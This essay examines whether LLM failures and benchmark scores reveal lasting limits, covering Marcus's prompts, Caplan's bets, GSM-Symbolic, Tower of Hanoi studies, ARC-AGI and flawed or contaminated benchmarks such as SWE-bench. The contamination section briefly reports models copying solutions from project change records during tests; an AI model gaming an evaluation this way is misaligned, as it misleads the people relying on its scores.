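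GPT-4 scored 10 out of 10 on both questions about what a particular economist had argued, but only 3 out of 10 on whether licensing mechanics would raise their wages, a question that required basic supply-and-demand reasoning.

Barnett also gave GPT-4's answers an A in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* (2023), but he wasn't sure that it could win the bet. His caution makes sense, because even a model with a 70 percent chance of an A on each midterm would get at least five As out of six only 42 percent of the time.

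GPT-4 did well on Caplan's economics exam but very badly on another teacher's questions. *GPT-4 Fails Economics* (2023) describes questions taken from recent final exams in a second-year course at the University of Rochester. GPT-4 scored 4 out of 90, and the older ChatGPT scored 0. Neither this result nor Caplan's was enough to judge GPT-4's ability in undergraduate economics as a whole, because each came from a single teacher's questions.

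Caplan based his failed forecast on a 95 percent figure and a single exam result. The figure might be a fair estimate for new technologies in general, but he couldn't tell from either one how fast this particular technology was improving.

### Did the models just learn the famous examples?

Marcus has argued since 2022 that companies may train new models on the examples that older models got wrong. The companies keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't rule this out. By 2025 he had also pointed out that a company could pay people to produce many variations of a known problem.

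A model might be trained on Marcus's article simply because it is on the web, but the article mostly contains the wrong answers, so copying it wouldn't obviously help. A company could instead add the right answers to the training data on purpose, and the model might then pass those prompts without being any better at others. If the company added thousands of variations, the model might really learn to solve that type of problem, and Marcus's objection would be that its success doesn't extend to other types.

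A model that has only memorised the famous examples should fail new ones of the same difficulty, and several people have checked this:

- In 2022, Alexander tried a similar example alongside each of Marcus's prompts and concluded that OpenAI hadn't added Marcus's own examples by hand.
- The reader who retested GPT-4 saw somebody else report that it did just as well on a couple of reworded prompts.
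- Caplan's first thought was that his blog post had got into GPT-4's training data. Caplan, in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* (2023), therefore tried an exam from a course he had never taught before, and GPT-4 got the highest score in the class.
- In 2025, Alexander answered Marcus by saying that GPT-4o could easily draw other scenes about as difficult as the five in the bet.

None of these checks was large or carefully controlled, but their results agree. Marcus himself reported a similar result when GPT-4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top.

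His main evidence for memorisation is that GPT-4o drew the published scenes correctly and did worse on unpublished ones. But his unpublished scene with five strange characters in a fixed order was also much more complicated than any scene in the bet. A fair comparison would use new scenes with the same number of objects and relations as the old ones. If a program got 90 percent of the old scenes right, memorisation would explain very little if it also got 85 percent of the matched new ones right, but would be the likely explanation if it got only 30 percent.

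The charge is therefore a good reason to distrust a retest that uses only the original wording, but it doesn't adequately explain the whole record, since the models also did well on most of the new examples of similar difficulty people tried.

### Two forecasts with different records

Someone who points to a failure may be predicting that AI will keep failing that particular item, or that people will keep finding simple failures of some kind. In these cases, the first prediction did badly and the second did well.

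GPT-4 passed all 15 prompts that Alexander had retested, GPT-4o drew all five scenes, and the grade on Caplan's midterm rose from a D to an A in about three months. Most of this doesn't count against Marcus, because he offered his prompts as illustrations and didn't predict that they would stay unsolved. Vitor and Caplan, however, bet on particular tasks.

The record probably makes old failures look more short-lived than they are, because people are more likely to write about a retest when the new model passes, just as they are more likely to share funny mistakes than correct answers. The Rochester exam also shows that a new model can make almost no progress on an old failure. Still, when a model fails at something easy for people, a later model will probably succeed, perhaps within a few years, though the date is uncertain.

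Passing a test item can also mean less than people expected. Alexander recalls Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 prediction that a program able to beat chess grandmasters would also be able to decide that chess was boring and that it preferred poetry. But Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion, couldn't even play checkers. Hofstadter assumed that a program that good at chess would have general intelligence, and a person who treats one solved prompt as proof of common sense makes a similar assumption.

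Critics have kept finding simple failures since 2020, as predicted. The dead cow, one-armed man and car wash failures all came after someone had shown that new models could pass old tests. In July 2025 Marcus predicted that failures of composition would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. The car wash is a different kind of failure, so it doesn't confirm his forecast, but it shows that leading models could still fail simple questions in 2026.

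This prediction is much easier to get right, though. With enough tries, a critic will find a failure whether a model gets one question in a hundred wrong or one in a thousand. That tenfold improvement would show up in the failure rate but not in a list of failures.

Marcus allowed for this in 2022, when he wrote that he and Davis might find fewer "absolute howlers per attempt" in GPT-4. In 2025 he reported finding half a dozen failures in less than an hour, but he didn't say how many requests he had made. His report of four failures in four tries at the scene on the stage is more informative because it includes the number of tries.

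Davis (2022) tested a claim that GPT-3 could tell meaningful questions from nonsense if the prompt told it to answer nonsense with "yo be real". He predicted that it would instead separate ordinary questions from unusual ones. He wrote new questions and published every one he ran with his final prompt. GPT-3 did dismiss some meaningful but odd questions as nonsense, including whether there are as many muses as planets. It also answered "I don't know" when asked whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the Iliad. Davis noted that GPT-3 still seemed to do better than chance, and that his sample was very small. Because he made his prediction first and reported the successes too, the failures are much more informative than a collection of the funniest ones would be.

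In 2022 Alexander also gave a 66 percent chance that, before 2030, somebody would build a language model that made few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, and perhaps did better than a ten-year-old. The car wash results from 2026 are mixed evidence on this forecast, because many models failed while the best did about as well as Li and colleagues' human raters.

Yann LeCun, who doubts that training on language alone can lead to human-level intelligence, has made a forecast that is harder to check. In an interview reported by Gamble in *AI for the Real World*, he said LLMs are "just never going to get there" on everyday tasks that need a little common sense, and certainly planning. His forecast covers a whole class of tasks, so a single answer can't settle it, whether the model correctly says the clothes are still at the dry cleaner's or wrongly advises walking to the car wash.

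LeCun gives a reason for his forecast, which Marcus's lists could not provide. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Yann LeCun*, he argues that people and animals learn how the world works largely by watching it, and can then predict what an action will do before trying it. A teenager learning to drive knows that turning towards a cliff would end badly, whereas a system without such a model of the world would have to drive off it thousands of times to find out. To test his forecast, someone would have to name the everyday tasks that depend on this kind of prediction and set the success rate on new examples at which an LLM would prove him wrong.

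## Which failures would point to a lasting limit?

To show that AI has a lasting limit, a sceptic needs a failure class, meaning a kind of error with a rule for generating new examples. ChatGPT's claim that "December" contains an X is a single error, which OpenAI could correct without improving anything else. A failure class would be a model getting school maths problems wrong when they include an irrelevant number, which anyone could check by writing a hundred new problems.

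If a model's accuracy drops when a tester changes only details that don't matter, that is much stronger evidence of a lasting limit than a collection of screenshots. A child who understands a sum about apples can also do it about pears, but the model's earlier right answers probably depended on details like these. That would fit Marcus's claim that companies fix the examples and leave the general problems. A defender also can't easily blame cherry-picking, because the tester reports every result.

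But a failure class still describes only the models somebody tested. It is better evidence of a lasting limit if it also passes these five tests:

1. The tester defines the class before seeing the results. Otherwise they can collect whatever the model happened to get wrong and invent a category for it.
2. Anyone can generate fresh examples, so a model can't pass by memorising the old ones.
3. People pass under the same conditions, with the same instructions, time and chance to take notes. If they don't, the task may just be hard or the questions unclear.
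4. Better elicitation doesn't remove the failure. Elicitation means the prompts, settings, tools and thinking time that a tester uses to bring out what a model can do.
5. The failure persists as models improve.

The fifth test matters most for a forecast, but nobody can apply it until the newer models exist. Until then, a sceptic needs a reason to expect the failure to last, such as a cause that future models will share.

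The fourth test is harder than it looks. The blogger nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]* pointed out that GPT-3 learned to continue text by thousands of people, many of whom were wrong. It might therefore give a wrong answer because that seemed a likely continuation. Researchers who study mice give them a reason to finish a maze by putting food at the end. The equivalent for a language model is a little extra training on the task, which shows it what the tester wants. In one comparison, BERT-Large with such training did about as well on most tasks as GPT-3, which is about 500 times larger but had only examples in its prompt.

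Extra training could also teach the model an ability it didn't have before. nost doubted that this mattered much, because adjusting a small fraction of a model's numbers can work as well as adjusting them all. Companies' later training of chatbots has probably made prompts less likely to hide an ability, but the car wash experiments show that this can still happen.

### School problems with new numbers

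In *GSM-Symbolic*, a well-known Apple study of one class of failure, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned each of 100 questions from the GSM8K benchmark into a template with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times and gave the resulting 5,000 questions to 25 models.

They also made the questions harder by adding conditions. In one question, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. If the price drops again to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, the hour costs $24. If bills over $10 also get a 25 percent discount, it costs $18.

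In the last version, they added a statement that sounds relevant but isn't. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

| Model | Original questions (%) | New names and numbers (%) | Two extra conditions (%) | Irrelevant statement (%) |
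|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85 | 81 | 38 | 18 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87 | 79 | 42 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 95 | 88 | 63 |
| o1-mini | 93 | 95 | 89 | 66 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 93 | 94 | 77 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that the models had seen some of the original questions in training. They hypothesised that current LLMs cannot do genuine logical reasoning and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data.

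The results with new names and numbers are weak evidence for this. GPT-4o's score hardly changed, and the smaller models' scores fell by only a few points. The study used only 100 original questions, so a model with a true accuracy of 87 percent could easily score anywhere from 80 to 94. Ivanova and colleagues object that the study's statistical test ignored this uncertainty. Mirzadeh and colleagues defend their test but concede that the drops are not statistically significant under the critics' assumptions.

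The irrelevant statements lowered even o1-preview's score by more than 15 points, a drop that chance can't explain. The failure was also hard to fix with better prompts. When the researchers added eight worked versions of the same question to the prompt, all without the irrelevant statement, the stronger models they tried did no better, though some weaker ones improved a lot.

The study easily passes the first two tests, but it has no human scores, and some of the models' errors are hard to interpret without them. One question is how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The intended answer is $60, but both o1 models answered $39, the difference for the food left after the donation. A person might also assume that the donation mattered. Other errors are clearer. When asked what Liam should pay now for school supplies, given that prices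 were 10 percent lower last year, o1-preview used last year's prices.

On the fifth test, the table gives the sceptics only limited support. The researchers trained a small model, Phi-3.5, on 10,000 problems with one extra condition, and it got slightly better at those but worse at problems with two. They took this as a sign that more training data wouldn't improve reasoning. But o1-preview solved 94 percent of the problems with two extra conditions, and it is hard to see how it could do that on newly generated problems just by copying. It was also less easily distracted than GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released a few months earlier. The study found a weakness in the models of 2024, but it didn't show that LLMs can't reason. The car wash results suggest that misleading details were still a problem for many models in 2026.

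### The argument from adversarial tests

*Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) draws on GSM-Symbolic and many similar results to argue that adversarial tests, which researchers deliberately design to be difficult for a model, reveal weaknesses that high benchmark scores hide. In Fodor's view, LLMs learn superficial shortcuts instead of the structure of a problem, so they do well on familiar questions and badly on slightly different ones.

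In one of his examples, GPT-4 scored zero on two of five versions of a test about other people's false beliefs, and nearly 100 percent on slightly different versions. In another, changing the order of the options in multiple-choice questions moved some models' scores by up to 25 percentage points. In a third, ChatGPT changed 20 to 40 percent of its answers when researchers reworded the questions.

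His best example also shows a cause of failure. Researchers trained BERT to solve logic problems, and it was almost perfect on new problems generated the same way. When they generated the same type of problem by another method, its accuracy fell close to chance on the harder ones. People couldn't see any difference between the two sets. BERT had learned statistical quirks of the first method, such as a link between some feature of a problem and its answer, that didn't hold in the second.

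These studies are much better evidence than screenshots because most of them alter questions by a fixed rule and report the scores. They also differ from tests that keep only the questions a model got wrong. But Fodor compares adversarial tasks to those psychologists use to expose biases in human thinking, and nobody concludes from those that people can't reason. Where he gives human scores, people make mistakes too. They correctly judged ungrammatical sentences 75 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for ChatGPT.

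Fodor's argument is weakest on the fifth test. Most of his evidence comes from BERT, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and other models without special training in reasoning. He acknowledged in February 2025 that reasoning models were too new for anyone to have evaluated them thoroughly, but he expected them to have the same problem because they still learn statistical patterns, both in the steps of an argument and in its conclusion. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but a statistical method might learn a general rule, as the networks that eventually learned modular addition did. He asked for independent tests of reasoning models on new problems, and Apple published some within a few months.

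### Puzzles that keep getting longer

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks on the first. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so five disks need 31, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

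The models had to write out every move, and a program checked the list. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking was nearly perfect with five disks. The reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and then fell to about zero. They did better than ordinary models on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds failed on large ones. Near the point of collapse, the reasoning models also used fewer thinking tokens as the puzzles got harder, although they were well below their token limit. Giving them the solution method in the prompt didn't help.

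Alex Lawsen soon published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), most of which Claude wrote. Lawsen noticed that some of the puzzles were impossible. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents have to cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution, but Apple had counted these cases as failures.

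He also argued that models shortened long lists of moves on purpose. One had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". He then asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and they nearly always succeeded, though he admits he ran too few trials to be sure.

Apple's researchers removed the impossible puzzles from a revised version of their paper, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks. They pointed out that models already failed the river crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. In Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, the first illegal move typically came at around move 40 of 255, long before a model could run out of space. According to Lawsen's corrected calculation, models have room to write out solutions for up to 12 or 13 disks. A model that makes an illegal move at move 40 isn't abbreviating its answer, so his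 explanation can't account for most of these failures.

A Spanish team (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) then repeated two of the experiments with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked for only a few moves at a time, so the length of the answer was no longer a problem, but the model still failed at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns began to struggle with only four. On solvable river crossings, though, Gemini managed as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four people. This is easier than it sounds, because two pairs can cross, one pair can bring the boat back, and they can repeat this until everyone is over. The hardest cases were four or five pairs with a boat for three, so a larger puzzle isn't always harder.

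The two sides also disagree about tools. Shojaee and colleagues compare a model that writes a program to a student who wants to use software in an exam on integration by hand. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands the method. Programming the Tower of Hanoi is also a standard exercise that models have probably seen in training, so doing it shows little about their ability to solve new puzzles. This is a good reason to exclude tools when studying how a model reasons unaided, but not when forecasting what AI will be able to do, because people will use AI with tools.

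### Why small errors look like a collapse

A model's sudden collapse on larger puzzles may not show that it never understood them. In a follow-up with nine puzzles, *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) say that genuine step-by-step reasoning should get worse gradually as puzzles grow, while pattern matching should fail abruptly. But a formula in the same paper undermines this distinction. If a model gets each move right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the answer, its chance of making L correct moves is about p^L. In the Tower of Hanoi, L roughly doubles with each added disk, so the success rate can drop abruptly even if p stays the same.

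| Disks | Moves | Solved if 99% of moves are right | Solved if 99.9% are right | Solved if 99.99% are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost never | 2% | 66% |

A model that gets 99 percent of moves right therefore solves most five-disk puzzles but hardly any eight-disk ones, even though it is equally accurate on each move. Few people would write out the 255 moves for eight disks without a mistake either, but Apple didn't test people, so we don't know whether this kind of failure passes the third test.

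Slips at a constant rate can't be the whole explanation, because they would tend to appear at about the same point in every puzzle. Claude made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with ten. The failure to benefit from the solution method also suggests a real problem with following a procedure. But the point of failure can shift so much with a model's settings that it is hard to regard as a fixed limit. When Apple's researchers turned off random sampling for DeepSeek-R1, it failed a block-stacking puzzle with only four blocks, whereas with sampling it didn't collapse until there were 30.

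Utsho and colleagues included newer models, such as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and still found abrupt drops in accuracy, often of more than 50 percent. But any system that sometimes makes mistakes will fail if the puzzle is long enough, so whether the failure point moves matters more than whether failures persist. Even large improvements would move it only slightly. In the table, a model with a tenth of the errors can handle only about three more disks.

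Another way to solve long puzzles is to catch the errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system treats each move as a separate task, prompts an LLM for it several times, discards suspicious answers and accepts the first move to lead the others by a set number of votes.

Suppose the LLM is right 99 percent of the time, always makes the same wrong move when it errs, and needs a lead of four votes. The chance of accepting a wrong move is then

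1 / (1 + 99^4), or about 1 in 96 million.

Over the whole puzzle, the chance of any mistake is about 1 percent. With a single answer for each move, the chance of finishing correctly would be practically zero. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, so voting won't help with a question that a model always gets wrong. Somebody also has to know how to divide the task into small steps, which is easy for this puzzle but may be very hard for running a company. A single model's reliability remains limited, as the paper acknowledges, but that limit doesn't apply in the same way to a system built from many calls to the model.

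### What a proof of impossibility can show

An experiment can test only models that exist, while a mathematical proof can cover every model of a certain type, including ones nobody has built. A proof could therefore give a reason to expect a failure to last, which the experiments do not. But a proof applies only when its assumptions hold.

Suppose a chatbot is given a list of instructions for swapping five different cups, two at a time, and has to say where each cup ends up. Nearly all current chatbots use a design called the transformer, which passes text through a fixed number of layers before producing the next piece. A transformer that has to answer immediately can therefore do only a fixed number of sequential steps, however long the list is. Theorists have shown that if a widely believed but unproven assumption about computation is true, no such transformer with limited numerical precision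 can solve this problem for lists of every length.

A larger model may handle ten swaps, or even a thousand, without contradicting the result. The result also applies only when the model answers at once. If the model writes down the order of the cups after every swap, the theoretical limit disappears, and Mirzadeh and colleagues cite work by Liu and colleagues that supports this. But writing out the steps can take a vast amount of text, and each extra line is another chance to make a mistake.

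Tools can remove other limits. State space models, an alternative to transformers, compress everything they have read into a fixed-size memory. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) gave such models an external memory and trained them on small problems. They could then solve logic problems with 1,000 linked elements, far more than in training. The gains on the Tower of Hanoi were smaller, as one might expect, since each extra disk doubles the length of the answer.

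A proof of a lasting limit on AI would have to cover the whole system, including its notes, tools and repeated attempts. Alan Turing gave one such proof in 1936, showing that no program can work out, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. But this limit applies to all computers, and there is no good evidence that people can solve the problem either, so it gives no reason to think that AI will remain below human level.

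### The ARC-AGI tests

The clearest long-running test of the sceptics' case is ARC-AGI, a series of benchmarks that began in 2019. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report from the organisation that runs them, describes the aim as tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI". The series was designed to meet the first three of the five tests, because its designers choose the type of task in advance, keep making new examples and check that people can solve them.

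In the first two versions of the ARC-AGI benchmark, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-1 looked like a lasting limit for a long time. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), scores on it stayed below 20 percent until 2024. ARC-AGI-2 has puzzles that combine several rules.

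ARC-AGI-3 is made up of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. The score depends on efficiency as well as success. ARC Prize counts the actions a system takes to complete each level, compares them with a human baseline, and averages the scores across levels and games (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). A system that finished every level but wasted many moves would score well below 100 percent, so a score of 60 percent doesn't mean that a system finished 60 percent of the levels.

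| Test | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | below 20% until 2024 | 98% by July 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% in May 2025 | 92.5% in July 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.50% at release in March 2026 | 62.7% in September 2026 |

The first gap lasted about five years, while the second mostly closed in 14 months. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reported a score of 30.16 percent on ARC-AGI-3, and its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reported 62.7 percent. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* had interpreted low scores on a preview of the games as a sign that AI systems could not learn independently, an ability central to human intelligence. That may have been a fair description of the models at the time, but it was a poor guide to what models could do six months later.

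GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9 percent on the same day with a different harness, the software that shows a model the state of the game and passes on its moves. A harness also affects how much of the earlier play the model can still use, which matters because a long game can produce more text than a model can handle at once. ARC Prize's standard harness treats every company's models alike, so 62.7 percent is the right figure for comparing them. The other harness used features OpenAI had designed for managing this information. Since the model was the same, the extra 37 points weren't progress over time. They suggest that Astra lost many of its points on the standard harness because it lost track of what it had already learned, not because it couldn't work out the games.

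OpenAI concluded that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3", meaning that the test can no longer measure improvement. People who agree can argue that customers use a whole system, not a bare model, and that a person playing the games also relies on memory. The Next Web took the sceptical view in the title of its report, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (September 2026). On this view, the company's engineers supplied part of the ability, so a high score achieved with their help is weaker evidence of how the model would cope with something unfamiliar. How much weaker depends on whether the harness also helps with other long tasks or mainly suits these games. ARC Prize says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI.

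Sceptics can point out that ARC Prize has twice found new tasks that people could do and the best models couldn't. Marcus and Davis had a similar record with their prompts. But ARC Prize designed its tests much more carefully, and none of the failures they exposed lasted. If ARC Prize makes a fourth version, its first scores will show whether it is still possible to find such tasks, and later scores will show how long the gap lasts. A task that people found easy, and that models kept failing for years with any harness, would be far better evidence of a lasting limit than anything in the series so far.

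## Are benchmarks better evidence than examples?

Benchmarks are usually better than examples for measuring how often a model succeeds. The ARC-AGI scores showed how quickly AI improved at one kind of task, which a list of failed puzzles could not have shown. But many benchmarks have serious faults, which people have often found by looking closely at single examples.

People who post a wrong answer seldom say how many questions they asked. With a good benchmark, we know how many questions there were, what kind of task they represent and what conditions the model worked under, and other people can repeat the test. FrontierMath, a set of several hundred extremely hard mathematics problems, shows how detailed the conditions can be. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model may run Python code and use up to a million tokens on each problem. If it reaches 660,000 tokens, it must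 submit an answer in its next message.

Differences in how a benchmark is run can explain conflicting scores. In April 2025 Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's o3 scored about 10 percent on FrontierMath, much less than OpenAI had announced in December. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* pointed out that OpenAI had tested a prerelease version of o3 and that the problem set had changed since OpenAI's test.

### Eighty out of a hundred

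Suppose a model gets 80 out of 100 questions right, and a user remembers one of the 20 it got wrong. The failure is real, but somebody else could choose any of the 80 correct answers and give the opposite impression. The score includes both, and we can calculate how precise it is. If s is the score and n is the number of questions, the standard error is

SE = √(s(1 − s) / n).

For a score of 80 out of 100, the standard error is 0.04, or 4 percentage points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends about twice that far in each direction, so the model's success rate on similar questions is probably between 72 and 88 percent. The one failure a user remembers is consistent with almost any success rate.

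Small differences between scores can be luck too. If a second model gets 88 of the 100 questions right, the 8-point difference has a standard error of about 5 points, so the models might be equally good. Comparing their answers question by question would give a more precise result, because both models answered the same questions. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 16 percent used statistical tests or gave any estimate of uncertainty when comparing results.

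The interval also assumes that the 100 questions are like a random sample of the tasks we care about. Bean and colleagues found that 12 percent of benchmarks took all their questions from whatever data was easiest to obtain. In their example, examiners choose easy numbers for a mathematics exam that doesn't allow calculators, so a model's score on it wouldn't predict how well the model handles larger numbers. Adding more questions from the same exam would narrow the confidence interval without fixing this problem.

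### When the test is wrong

A model can also fail a question because the question is broken. This was a serious problem in SWE-bench Verified, which developers widely used to measure how well AI can write software. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a real problem that programmers had already fixed in a public software project. The model gets the old code and a description of the problem, and has to fix it. It passes if the new code passes a set of tests that the model can't see.

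In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in at least 59.4 percent of the tasks. In one, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used a different name would fail.

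OpenAI audited the tasks that models found difficult, so the share of flawed tasks is probably lower across the whole benchmark. But the 82 or so flawed tasks it found still make up 16 percent of the benchmark. If nobody could pass those without inside knowledge, an excellent programmer would score at most about 84 percent. The best model had already scored 80.9 percent, so flawed tasks may account for much of the gap between that score and 100 percent.

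OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, instead. It withdrew that advice in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these to be broken, while a separate group of engineers counted 249. Another programmer, who describes auditing the whole set in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15 to 24 percent of the tasks were unsolvable. That estimate is lower partly because a broken task can still be easy to pass, for example if its tests don't check the whole fix.

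FrontierMath had a similar flaw, even though expert mathematicians had written and checked it. On 12 June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version that dealt with errors in 42 percent of the problems.

| Benchmark | Number of problems | Flawed problems found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | about 82, among the 138 audited |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 200 to 249 |
| FrontierMath | 350 | 135 corrected and 12 removed |

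Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that all the models scored higher after FrontierMath was corrected, though they ranked in much the same order. So some of the earlier "failures" had probably been correct answers marked wrong because of errors in the answer key. Anyone who had used the old scores to show how far AI was from expert mathematics would have exaggerated the gap.

But broken tasks don't always lower the score. The best model on SWE-bench Pro passed 80.3 percent of tasks, which leaves about 144 failures. Since at least 200 tasks were broken, that model must have passed dozens of them. Some had lax tests that accepted an incomplete fix. On others, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or memorized the answer.

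### Questions the model has seen before

Contamination can make a model look better than it is. SWE-bench Verified is especially vulnerable because its tasks and solutions come from public software projects. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about the tasks, and all three could reproduce some of the original fixes or the exact wording of the descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash did this for one task after seeing only the task's ID number.

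OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description didn't clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned the setting and recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced it. A good model that hadn't seen the solution would have unfairly failed this task, while GPT-5.2 passed because it had seen it. Scores on the same benchmark can therefore be too low for one model and too high for another.

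Models can also find answers during a test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, measured the effect by comparing models' accuracy on original and reworded questions. They first checked the method on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on leaked test questions. Those models had an advantage of about 19 percentage points on the original wording. Models trained only on legitimate practice questions had no such advantage.

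Xiao and Cheng then applied the method to 47 publicly released models. Rewording the questions hardly changed the ranking, and no model moved more than three places. If every model has seen the same questions, all the scores may be too high but still rank the models correctly.

The paper's evidence is stronger for the ranking than for inflated scores. The 19-point advantage came from deliberate leaks, and the typical public model showed no more sign of memorisation than the older model used as a baseline. The paper also covers only open models, most from 2024 or earlier, so the result may not hold for the leading models of 2026.

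Fodor thinks leaked questions are only part of the problem. He cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. When people practise for an IQ test, their scores go up but become less useful for predicting how they will do at other things. Developers can adapt a model to a benchmark much more thoroughly than a person can practise for a test, even without showing the model the answers. Fodor also cites a science benchmark on which GPT-4 got 65 percent of the public physics questions right but only 26 percent of newly generated ones. Leaked questions are a likely explanation, although the new questions may also have been harder.

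Benchmark designers can reduce contamination by keeping their questions private, as Epoch AI does with nearly all of FrontierMath. But OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, so outsiders have to trust that OpenAI doesn't train models on those problems.

### When all the scores are high

Saturation is the point at which the best models' scores are so close together that a benchmark no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 benchmarks and judged 29 of them saturated. They took the difference between the best and fifth-best scores, divided it by its standard error to get R, and calculated

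S = e^(−R²).

S is close to 1 when the difference is small compared with the uncertainty, and close to 0 when it is large.

The result depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues measured uncertainty. They replaced each benchmark's number of questions with its square root to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the analysis. A test with 10,000 questions would count as having 100. If the best model scored 92 percent on that test and the fifth-best scored 88 percent, S would be about 0.4, which they class as moderate saturation. With the real number of questions, S would be practically zero. When they tried the real numbers, the benchmarks stayed in roughly the same order, but fewer than a fifth remained in the same category. Their finding that older benchmarks tend to be more saturated is therefore more reliable than the figure of 29.

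Models may have mastered a saturated benchmark, but as scores rise, flawed questions make up a larger share of the remaining failures. Suppose 5 percent of the answers in the key are wrong and every model loses those marks. These errors in the key then account for a tenth of the marks lost by a model that scores 50 percent, and five-sixths of those lost by a model that scores 94 percent. So when a very good model fails a question on an old benchmark, it is worth checking the question before drawing conclusions about the model.

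### What does the score measure?

A benchmark has construct validity if it measures what its designers say it measures. Bean and colleagues found that only about half of the articles they reviewed gave any evidence of construct validity, and that fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. Two reasoning tests often ranked the models no more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test did, although they should have if the two kinds of test really measure different things. Across several groups of benchmarks, being marked the same way predicted similar rankings better than covering the same subject did.

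One of the clearest problems was with BBQ, a test of social bias. A typical question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Models' ranking by accuracy on BBQ was closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests. When a company reports a better BBQ score, its model may therefore reason better without being any less biased in other situations.

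These results don't prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same ability in an LLM. A model with more and better training is likely to improve at both, so the rankings would be similar even if the tests measured different things. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate out general ability. Their results are a reason to doubt precise claims about a model's "reasoning score", but benchmarks may still track something general and useful.

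People can also misread a high score by assuming that a model needs the same abilities as a person to do well on a test. Fodor makes this objection to FrontierMath, whose designers say that its problems require deep understanding and creative insight. That may be true for people, but a model might find another way to the final answer, and only the final answer is graded. People make much the same mistake when they judge a model's mathematics by its spelling.

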